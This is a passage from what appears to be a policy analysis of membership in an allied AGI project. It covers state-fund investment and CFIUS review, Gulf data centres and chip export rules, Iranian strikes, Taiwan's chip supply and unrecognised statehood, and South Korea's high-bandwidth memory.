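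State funds may well hold Class A shares, since Class N is mainly for business partners, but their votes would give them little influence. Anthropic reached a valuation of just under $1.8 trillion on its first day of trading, and at that price MGX's entire $49 billion would buy less than 3 per cent of the company.

According to CNBC, a company owned by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, agreed in March 2024 to buy about $500 million of Anthropic shares that carried no votes. The seller was the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

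Profit is enough to explain these purchases. A stake bought in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, was worth at least three times as much on the first day of trading, even after dilution from later share issues. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes MGX's gains. GIC planned to keep its stake after the flotation, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). But an AGI project that capped its profits or gave many of them away would be less attractive to state funds, which might then ask for something else in return.

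The US government can also limit a foreign investor's access to a company's technology. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can set conditions, such as denying the investor sensitive data, and the president can block a deal or order the investor to sell.

CFIUS does not have to wait for a foreigner to take control. Under a 2018 law it can also review a small stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets any of the following:

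- a seat on the board, or the right to attend its meetings as an observer
- access to technical information that is not public
- a part in important decisions about the technology.

The committee generally has no power over a small stake that brings none of these. Investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand can qualify for an exemption from the rules on small stakes, so Washington again trusts its Five Eyes partners more than its other allies.

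An allied project could apply the same rules to its own investors, but it would probably have to write them down, because CFIUS only has authority over investments in American businesses. That might not include an organisation created by treaty, and it doesn't include a data centre company in Germany or Japan. The project would also need to control resale. Anthropic's Class N shares generally turn into voting Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. If the project copied that rule, a government could get votes by buying non-voting shares from a company.

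### Influence without votes

An investor can have influence without a vote or a seat on the board. Amodei conceded in the memo that investors who might put money into future rounds gain some soft power, because a company that hopes for their money finds it harder to refuse them other things. He also worried that the largest investments might be hard to get without concessions. He proposed that Anthropic take what it could get without concessions, which he guessed was still many billions, and refuse if investors asked for them.

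This objection is serious because a state fund's interests go beyond its returns. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which wants American chips for its data centres. A company that needed MGX's money next year might be reluctant to argue against selling the UAE those chips. CFIUS could do little about this pressure, because it need not involve secret information or formal rights.

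But this problem would exist whether or not the fund's government had a seat. As a member, the UAE could still threaten to withhold its next investment, and it would also have votes. The project would do better to depend less on future payments. It could take the whole sum at the start, limit how much any one government may invest, and raise money from many sources so that it could continue without any one of them.

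Anthropic's arrangements with its suppliers show why the timing matters. Before the flotation, Google had offered another $20 billion of financing under certain conditions. Google then bought about $10 billion of shares, which reduced the remaining offer to $10 billion. Anthropic already has the money from the shares, but it must still meet conditions to get the rest. Zinner notes that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, though this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

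### When money would justify a seat

Under the entry test's leak calculation, a careless tenth member with a vote but little access to secrets would have to contribute roughly $8 billion a year more than it would under a contract. MGX's $10 billion a year might seem enough.

MGX invests the money and expects it back with a profit, so the project gains only what it saves by not raising the same amount from other investors. If MGX put in its whole $49 billion and accepted a return two percentage points lower than other investors wanted, the project would save about $1 billion a year. The project would gain much more from a government that gave it the money, but none of the funds in the table does that.

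MacAskill's draft treaty makes it much too easy to buy votes. A government that invested $49 billion in a $1 trillion project could get 4.9 per cent of the votes, more than two and a half times the average for the eight smaller founders. For $147 billion, a group of Gulf funds could buy the extra 14.7 percentage points that the United States needs for a two-thirds majority. The project could avoid this problem and still take money from governments outside the founding group by giving them shares without votes, as the draft does for companies, though some governments would then invest less.

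Money could justify a seat if AI shares had crashed, Congress and the existing members had refused to pay, and the project would stop without one government's help. Even then, the project should first offer that government a higher return, early access to its models or a guaranteed share of the profits. If the government still insisted on a vote and met the project's minimum standards on security and repression, the project could give it a seat. Because the shortage would be temporary, the seat should expire after a few years or once the project had repaid the money.

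The project could more reasonably ask for money from countries that qualify on other grounds. Japan and Germany could pay for part of the project in proportion to their economies, which would spread the cost and give them a reason to want the project to succeed. Their payments could determine how much influence they got, as in the F-35 programme.

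## The Gulf states: energy and data centres, exposure and autocracy

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar could offer an allied project electricity, data centres and money. The UAE is furthest ahead, with a large American-backed site under construction and easier access to American chips than its neighbours have. Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions but has raised little outside money for them so far. Qatar's main project is an investment partnership.

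### Planned and working data centres

The UAE had 476 megawatts of working data centres in 2026, the most in the Gulf, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts early in the year, up from 68 in 2021, as Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. These totals include ordinary data centres that run websites and banking systems, so each country's capacity for AI is smaller than its total.

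In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati AI company G42 leads the work, and the first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data centre directory, still showed no working capacity at the site in mid-November 2026. The entry projected 200 megawatts in December, with computing power equal to about 253,000 H100 chips, and the full gigawatt in January 2028, equal to about 2 million. The December projection relies on a satellite image from November 2025, when the first two buildings were partly complete.

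Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, aims for 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. Some of its systems already serve customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). A 360-megawatt site at Neom will open in stages from late 2027. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has made a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts there. Humain will also add 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

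Humain has yet to find most of the money for its 2030 target. The target would cost about $72 billion at $37.9 billion a gigawatt, Epoch's estimate for Stargate UAE. Humain signed financing deals worth $667 million in November, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), and was also seeking $2.5 billion for a data centre fund. Together these would cover less than 5 per cent of the cost. Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund wants its companies to depend on it less.

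Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has a $20 billion data centre partnership with the investment firm Brookfield, according to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026). Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $30 billion to $50 billion, so the partnership could pay for roughly 400 to 670 megawatts.

### Could American sites replace them?

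The United States could easily replace the computing power the Gulf will have in the next two years. OpenAI's site in New Mexico should hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by late 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. That is two and a half times as many as Stargate UAE at full size. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, so the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would add little more than 1 per cent to that total.

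The full 5-gigawatt campus would be harder to replace, if the UAE builds it. But G42 buys its chips from the same manufacturers as American companies. As long as chips are scarcer than data centres with the electricity to run them, each chip installed in Abu Dhabi is one fewer for Texas, and the Gulf adds nothing to the project's total computing power. It helps only if American companies have more chips than they can power.

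The Gulf's energy is cheap, but its spare capacity is limited. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The UAE also has not shown that it builds faster than the US. Workers began clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025, so the first 200 megawatts will have taken at least 18 months. OpenAI's first buildings in Abilene, Texas, took about 15 months.

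Soliman also argues that the Gulf's location is an advantage. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. The difference could matter for spoken conversation, but not for training or when a model takes several seconds to answer.

OpenAI and other American companies already get Gulf computing power by contract, so under the third step of the entry test, the data centres are a reason to do business with these countries but not to admit them to the coalition.

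### Who can buy chips without a licence

In July 2026 the US Commerce Department relaxed its chip controls for the UAE. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The exemption also covers G42, the related company Core42 and eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence or separate approval.

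The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or the department renews it. Hancock reports that G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The permission for the Emirati government and its armed forces has no expiry date.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working data centres of all kinds, 2026 | 476 MW | 467 MW | No figure |
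| Main AI plans | 5 GW campus | 1.9 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | $20 billion partnership |
| Licence for advanced AI chips | Not for approved buyers | Required | Required |

The rule moved the UAE into an export group made up of NATO countries and other allies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes. The Commerce Department praised the UAE's export controls, but also cited Emirati help in the war against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Freifeld also quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 per cent of a Trump cryptocurrency company. Because the decision may have had these other motives, it is weak evidence that American officials would trust the UAE with model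 weights.

### G42's break with China

G42 once worked closely with Chinese companies. It used Huawei equipment, ran COVID-19 tests with the genetics company BGI and held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. American officials feared that it would pass American technology to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and put its own president, Brad Smith, on G42's board. The two companies also signed a security agreement negotiated with the American and Emirati governments.

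The UAE made a broader promise in 2025. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The Gulf states still have other links to China. G42's stakes in Chinese companies reportedly passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investor with ties to G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. The Emirati air force trained with China's in Xinjiang in 2023 and 2024. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei and Alibaba both offer cloud services, and the state oil company Aramco said in 2025 that it was running a DeepSeek model in its data centre. Qatar has 27-year contracts to sell gas to two Chinese state companies. Chinese firms and officials therefore have many ordinary reasons to be in these countries, which would make spies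 harder to notice, though none of these links proves that any of the three would leak American secrets.

American rules still give the chips some protection. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that sellers need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if it operates in the UAE. They also need one if they know the chips will train models for a Chinese organisation to use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But a Chinese company could rent computing power through an intermediary without the seller ever finding out.

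These safeguards are much better suited to keeping chips in the UAE than to protecting a model. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but the count would not show whether someone had copied the model's weights.

### The Iranian strikes

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. The strikes disrupted banking and payments, and Amazon was still reporting problems in the region in September.

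RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose. Such strikes could frighten off investors, disrupt daily life and perhaps damage computers that American or Israeli forces relied on. An Iranian news agency then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. The video showed the site's location, which was not publicly known and is near an air base that hosts American troops.

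Some people in Washington concluded that companies should move their AI work out of the Gulf, a view that *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (Soliman, 2026) describes and disputes. RUSI warns that American ownership may now make a data centre a target, but notes that cheap energy, state money and a position between East and West still favour building in the region.

Soliman thinks the damage changes little, because Gulf governments invest with decades in mind and can absorb losses that would alarm ordinary shareholders. Air defences also worked fairly well. By 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and about 93 per cent of the missiles and about 95 per cent of the drones had failed to reach their targets.

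Those rates are less reassuring for a single valuable site. If each drone independently had a 4.9 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 14 would have an even chance of at least one hit, and one who sent 50 would have a 92 per cent chance. One hit would not destroy a campus, but the March strikes caused more than six months of disruption.

The Emirati authorities seem to take the danger seriously. Reuters reports that they will probably spread most of the 5-gigawatt campus across the country, and are considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains. The first gigawatt is expected to go ahead at the original site with some extra protection, and G42 says work is progressing as planned. Spreading the campus out would limit the damage from an attack, but would make the model easier to steal if each site held a copy.

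Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar in June 2025, and Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha that September. If the project admitted both Qatar and Israel, one member could bomb another.

A project could still serve customers from Gulf sites, since it could redirect their requests after an attack, as Amazon advised its customers to do. Training its most important model there would be much riskier, because an attack would delay training until the project found enough chips to continue.

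### Repression at home and force abroad

All three countries are monarchies that tolerate little political opposition. The UAE also has a record of using technology for surveillance. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that ToTok, a popular messaging app, was a spying tool of the Emirati government. ToTok offered free video calls, which the UAE blocked on WhatsApp and Skype. Its developers denied spying, but Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. The Associated Press reported that G42 was the sole registered shareholder of the company behind ToTok.

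A capable AI model would make such an app far more useful to a security service, because the model could read every message, while human officers have time for only a small share.

In July 2024 an Emirati court sentenced 43 people to life in prison in a mass trial of dissidents. Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, and in 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia, which wanted information about its critics. Qatar is less repressive, but it gave life sentences to two lawyers who had protested against an election law, and a 2024 referendum ended elections to its advisory council. If the project denied a vote on the AI's training to governments that jail their opponents, none of the three would get one.

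The UAE's conduct abroad raises a separate problem. UN experts reported in January 2024 that allegations that it had supplied weapons to the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war, were credible. The United States concluded a year later that the group had committed genocide. The UAE denies arming it. Sudan sued the UAE at the International Court of Justice, but the court dismissed the case in May 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the facts.

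The three governments also quarrel with one another. Saudi Arabia and the UAE blockaded Qatar from 2017 to 2021. If a project gave all three the same AI, they could use it against each other in the next dispute.

### Engagement and its limits

Supporters of selling AI technology to the Gulf argue that these governments will buy it from somebody, and that selling them American chips gives Washington influence it would otherwise lose to China. G42's break with Huawei is good evidence for this. Soliman reports that in May 2026 Yousef al-Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, said of American technology that "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying".

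Opponents reply that the sales strengthen autocracies, whether or not they help counter China. The July rule supports this objection, because it lets the Emirati armed forces buy advanced chips without a licence and sets no new condition on using them for surveillance. China is also short of advanced chips, so it might not have been able to supply the Gulf on the same scale. It could supply models more easily, because its open-weight models also run on American chips. Selling the chips therefore does not by itself keep Chinese AI out of the Gulf.

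The engagement argument is persuasive for some conditional sales but gives little support to membership, because G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers in return for chips and investment, without getting a vote in any AGI project. The United States also keeps more influence over a customer whose permission to buy can expire than over a member with permanent rights.

### What the project could safely place there

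Since hosting a model exposes its weights, the project could limit the danger by sending the Gulf only models it already sells widely and expects to replace soon. It could keep its newest models and training runs elsewhere.

The earlier leak calculation shows why giving the UAE full access would be a bad bargain. Under its illustrative figures, a careless member costs the others an expected $83 billion a year. Stargate UAE is worth $37.9 billion, so even if the UAE gave all of it to the project for free, that would cover less than half of one year's loss. The UAE may be more careful than the calculation assumes, but it is selling the capacity, so the project would gain much less than $37.9 billion.

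Votes in the coalition would give three Gulf autocracies a say in what the AI is trained to do, without making the Gulf sites safer or more productive.

G42's permission expires in April 2027, when Washington could ask for better terms. It could require G42 to identify everyone who rents its chips, admit inspectors and refuse work for domestic surveillance. American ownership of G42 would make such terms easier to enforce, though the data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi, within reach of the Emirati government and Iranian drones.

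## Taiwan: indispensable chips and disputed statehood

The project could replace the Gulf's data centres, but not Taiwan's chip factories. About 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, which AI needs, come from Taiwan, according to *All-In on AI* (2026), a study of the chip partnership by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. TSMC makes nearly all of them. On supply alone, only the Netherlands has a comparable claim to a seat. But few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force.

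### How long replacement would take

TSMC is building a second base in Phoenix, Arizona. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to its planned investment there, bringing the total to $265 billion and 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the US standards agency NIST. The chip industry names each manufacturing generation in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations.

| Arizona plant | Generation | Progress |
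|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Building finished in 2025, volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and the generation after it | Volume production due by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | – | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth | – | Construction began on 4 December 2026, no production date |
| Packaging | – | Early construction began in 2026 |

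The entry for the fourth plant comes from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and the others come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The second plant will have stood for about two years before it ships chips in volume, because TSMC has to install the equipment and get the line to produce usable chips consistently, and customers then have to test their designs on it. The first plant took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. At that pace, the fifth would reach volume production in mid-2030.

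Packaging, which connects a processor to its high-bandwidth memory, is a separate obstacle because TSMC does most of it in Taiwan. Until Arizona has enough packaging capacity, a processor made in Phoenix may have to cross the Pacific for packaging before anyone can use it.

The City of Phoenix expects TSMC's finished Arizona site to hold around 30 per cent of the company's capacity for 2 nm and newer chips, which would presumably leave the other 70 per cent in Taiwan. TSMC also keeps expanding in Taiwan. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that another plant there will start production in the first half of 2028. Samsung and Intel make advanced chips too, but neither could quickly match TSMC's volume, and a designer who switched to either would have to adapt the chip to a different process.

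The project will therefore depend on Taiwan into the 2030s. If it lost the island's factories, the chips already in its data centres would keep working, but it could hardly grow.

### What a seat would add to a purchase contract

Forethought suggests that governments commit to buying a very large number of chips at a future date, which would make it less risky for TSMC and Nvidia to build more capacity. TSMC could accept such an order whether or not Taiwan had a vote in the coalition.

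Taiwan could in theory refuse to supply the project unless it got a seat. In the earlier Shapley example, a sole supplier was worth as much to the project as the United States. But Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States and hopes for American help if China attacks, so it could hardly risk carrying out the threat. The same dependence weakens the political case for admitting it. Taiwan is a democracy and would probably vote sensibly on how to train the AI, but it would rarely oppose the United States, and restraining the United States is one of the main reasons to have other members.

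A promise to defend Taiwan might protect the project from a blockade or an invasion, which neither a contract nor a vote for Taipei would do. Amodei's coalition would include mutual defence, but the United States has had no defence treaty with Taiwan since 1980. Its Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for selling Taiwan defensive weapons but does not commit the United States to defend it. Admitting Taiwan on Amodei's terms would be a much bigger decision than giving it a seat on the board of an AI project, because it would commit the members to a possible war with China.

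Taiwan also can't guarantee the chip supply by itself. Its factories need gallium and germanium, which come almost entirely from Chinese companies. They also need helium, and Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium until the war with Iran halted production. The project would need stockpiles and other sources of these materials whatever status it gave Taiwan.

### Dealing with a government that few recognise

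About a dozen states have diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Three of them are the Pacific island countries of Palau, Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan pledges closer cooperation with Pacific allies at PIF gathering* (2026). None of the nine coalition founders that Forethought proposes has diplomatic relations with Taiwan.

The United States broke off official relations with Taiwan in 1979. It now works through the American Institute in Taiwan, and Taiwan works through the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in Washington. Supply Chain Dive describes each as "an unofficial representative office". The offices signed the January 2026 trade deal. The U.S. Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, issued in February, calls the other party "the Taiwan side" and promises benefits to "both territories". Both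 phrases avoid calling Taiwan a country.

The wording has not stopped the two governments from doing serious business, including large arms sales, but it does make it harder for Taiwan to join agreements that several governments sign together, as Pax Silica showed. On 27 January 2026, American and Taiwanese representatives signed a joint statement agreeing to "endorse the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration" and to work "in close coordination" with its signatories. Taiwan did not sign the declaration. Jacob Helberg, who designed Pax Silica, had said in December that Taiwan might sign later if the two sides could agree on the text (Lin, *Lai*, 2026). Helberg and Taiwan's economy minister witnessed the January signing (Taiwan Today, *Taiwan, US convene economic dialogue in Washington DC*, 2026).

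The statement still led to an agreement to cooperate on critical minerals, drones and undersea cables, the Taipei Times reported, and President Lai Ching-te said the two sides would set up working groups. In June Taiwan took part in the second Pax Silica summit, again without signing (TechNews, *台出席矽盛世峰會*, 2026).

### Joining as an economy

Taiwan belongs to some international bodies that do not require their members to be states. It joined the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members are "economies", in 1991 as "Chinese Taipei". It joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", under rules that admit any territory that runs its own foreign trade.

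Forethought's draft treaty borrows this device. It opens non-founding membership to "economic areas" and invites Chinese Taipei by name.

But Beijing had accepted the arrangement in both earlier cases. China joined APEC at the same time as Taiwan, and the WTO three weeks before Taiwan did. If China joined the AI project, the formula could work again, but the project could then keep few secrets from Beijing. If China stayed out, it would have no say over admissions, and the members could admit Taiwan under any name they liked. They might still choose "Chinese Taipei" to limit the diplomatic damage.

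APEC and the WTO deal mostly with trade policy, so Taiwan's membership in them doesn't show how to share model weights with it. Before sharing weights, the other members would need Taiwan to accept inspections and punish leaks. Taiwan can do both without being recognised as a state, since it has its own laws, police and courts. It would be harder to persuade eight other founders to make security agreements with a government they don't recognise. The United States could make one on the project's behalf through the two unofficial offices.

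### Would leaving Taiwan out bring China in?

Forethought would deny Taiwan a founding seat to make China more likely to join. This reasoning is plausible. Beijing treats Taiwan's status as a question of sovereignty and might refuse to join a treaty solely because it listed Taiwan among nine or ten founding states.

But the rest of the draft gives China much stronger reasons to stay out. China would have to accept the training limit without getting any of the founders' special rights, and even if it bought every share on sale, it could not block a major decision. Leaving Taiwan out would probably not persuade China to accept these terms, though it could matter if the United States first offered China far better ones.

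If the founders exclude Taiwan before talks with China begin, they also give Beijing something it wants and get nothing in return. They could instead leave the question open and settle it in the negotiations.

Exclusion might also make Taiwan less safe. In January 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described an American defence perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded that June. Historians still dispute whether the speech contributed to the invasion. If the coalition's founders included the other main chip-supply countries but not Taiwan, Beijing could similarly think that Washington cared less about the island. The effect would probably be small, since arms sales and naval deployments are better evidence of what the United States would do.

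The larger danger comes from the project itself. If Beijing believed that the members were close to AGI and that China would be powerless afterwards, it could try to slow them by blockading or destroying the factories that supplied their chips. Taiwan would face that danger whether it was a member, a partner or an ordinary supplier.

### The silicon shield and the move to Arizona

Many Taiwanese believe their chip industry protects them, an idea known as the "silicon shield". On this view, the United States would defend Taiwan because it could not do without the chips, and China would hesitate to start a war that wrecked an industry it also needs. The Stimson Center thinks AI could strengthen the shield because it makes American companies rely on Taiwan even more.

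Critics doubt that Taiwan's chip industry would deter a Chinese attack. China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed, and American export controls already deny it many of the best chips, so it has less to lose. Any deterrent effect would also weaken as production moved abroad. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term. Taiwan's government has called a 40 per cent shift "impossible", and the Stimson Center reports that the pressure has damaged Taiwanese trust in the United States.

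In the January trade deal, Taiwanese companies promised at least $250 billion of direct investment in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. In return, a company building an American plant could import chips equal to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying any future chip tariff. Once the plant was finished, the quota would fall to 1.5 times its capacity.

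Suppose a plant will make 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a year. Its owner could import 250,000 wafers' worth of chips a year during construction and 150,000 afterwards. With the plant's own output, the total would stay at 250,000, but the American-made share would rise from zero to 40 per cent, the administration's target.

By late May Washington had no timetable for the chip tariff, so the quotas offered relief from a tariff that was not yet in force (Reuters' *Taiwan says US has no timetable for chip tariffs* (2026)). The January deal capped general tariffs at 15 per cent, but the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on which the cap was based. In July Washington set a 10 per cent rate on some Taiwanese goods, which Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) describes as provisional. In November Washington was still deciding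 what tariff rates to set for 16 large trading partners, including Taiwan (應's *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅* (2026)).

The United States has therefore obtained huge investments from Taiwan through tariffs and customers' orders, without offering it a vote on any decision. But the terms have been so unstable that Taiwan has good reason to want a firmer commitment before it helps move more of its industry abroad.

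### How well Taiwan keeps secrets

The best-documented recent leak from TSMC went to a Japanese company. Chen Li-ming, an engineer, left TSMC for the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, which sells chipmaking equipment to TSMC. According to the indictment, between mid-2023 and the first half of 2025 Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues for trade secrets. Tokyo Electron allegedly used the material to improve its etching machines and win orders for TSMC's 2 nm plants. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated and filed a complaint on 8 July 2025.

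In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison. Three people who had worked at TSMC received six, three and two years, and a Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended sentence and a fine. The case was the first against a company under Taiwan's National Security Act, and the defendants could appeal (Taipei Times (2026)). The court found that Chen had acted to improve his own job performance, according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026).

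This record is good on punishment but much weaker on prevention. The leak may have gone on for two years before TSMC acted. That delay does little harm when the secrets are chip recipes, because a thief also needs the machines and the experience to use them. It would do more harm with stolen model weights, which work as soon as someone loads them onto enough chips. The case also counts against the assumption that Taiwan is the only weak point in the chip supply chain, because the secrets went to a company from Japan, a country Forethought would make a founder of the coalition.

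China is still the greater worry. Its chipmakers have hired Taiwanese engineers for years, most famously Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa as cover to recruit in Taiwan. The investigators had looked into about a hundred suspected cases of illegal recruitment since late 2020. In 2022 Taiwan made it a crime to steal "national core key technologies" for a foreign power, punishable by up to 12 years in prison, and it later added the most advanced chip processes to the protected list.

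Chinese spies have also reached the government. Taiwanese prosecutors charged 64 people with spying for China in 2024, up from 48 the year before, and in 2025 a court convicted a former aide to President Lai. The increase may reflect better policing as well as more spying. But China probably tries harder to recruit people in Taiwan than in almost any other candidate country, so secrets would be at risk there even if officials were as careful as those in Britain or Japan.

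### Member, partner or supplier

| | Full member | Bilateral partner | Supplier only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Treaty duty plus contracts | Long-term contracts with priority for the project | Ordinary orders |
| Vote | Yes | No | No |
| Access to models | By right | By agreement with Washington | As a customer, if Washington allows it |
| Project secrets in Taiwan | Chip designs, and possibly weights | Chip designs | Chip designs |
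| Beijing's likely reaction | Strong, above all to a founding seat | Protests | Little change |

TSMC already holds its customers' chip designs, so the risk to them is the same under every option. Full membership with a founder's rights would add the most dangerous risk, because China could seize a data centre holding decrypted weights if it invaded the island. Keeping one part of the encrypted key there would be much safer, since a captor would need five more parts, and giving Taiwan only a vote would be safer still.

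Treating Taiwan as an ordinary supplier would be easiest and would work as long as nothing went wrong, but it would give the project no priority over other buyers in a shortage and give Taiwan no assurance of benefiting from an AI built on its chips. Taiwan lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, along with everybody else.

A bilateral partnership fits the evidence best. The United States and Taiwan already have offices, a joint statement and planned working groups, and other governments can make their own arrangements. Britain signed an agreement with Taiwan in October 2026 on satellite communications, silicon photonics (chips that use light to carry data) and training semiconductor workers, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.K. sign science, technology deal covering 3 areas* (2026). The partnership could combine orders placed years ahead with security inspections at the factories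 that fill them. In return, Taiwan could get stable tariff terms and guaranteed access to AI models for defending its computer networks, which China attacks constantly.

The founders could also set a deadline for China to decide whether to join. If China refused, Forethought's reason for keeping Taiwan out would no longer apply. The founders could then offer Taiwan a vote under the name Chinese Taipei, without giving it a data centre or any part of the weights.

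## South Korea: memory chips and exposure to China

Every other founder that Forethought proposes recognises South Korea, so admitting it would avoid Taiwan's problem of disputed statehood. South Korea has also had a defence treaty with the United States since 1953. Its companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the memory that AI processors need, but both run large factories in China and sell many of their chips there, which gives Beijing ways to pressure Seoul.

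### What high-bandwidth memory does

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up this reading with thousands of tiny vertical connections through stacked chips of DRAM, the working memory found in every computer.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. Nvidia's H100 can do the arithmetic for one token in about 0.07 milliseconds, but it needs 21 milliseconds to read those 70 gigabytes of weights from its HBM. Operators offset this delay by answering many users at once, since one reading of the weights serves them all. With a server's ordinary memory, which might deliver 460 gigabytes a second, each reading would take about 152 milliseconds, and a single user would get fewer than 7 tokens a second instead of 48.

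Some processors don't need HBM because they store the weights in memory on the chip itself. But the first chips from the American company Groq hold only 230 megabytes each, so this model would need more than 300 of them.

### Seoul's bargaining position

Only three companies make HBM in large quantities:

| Company | HBM revenue, first quarter of 2026 | HBM revenue, second quarter | All DRAM revenue, third quarter |
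|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 20.6% |

The HBM shares come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*, and its second-quarter shares add up to 101 per cent. The DRAM shares come from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026).

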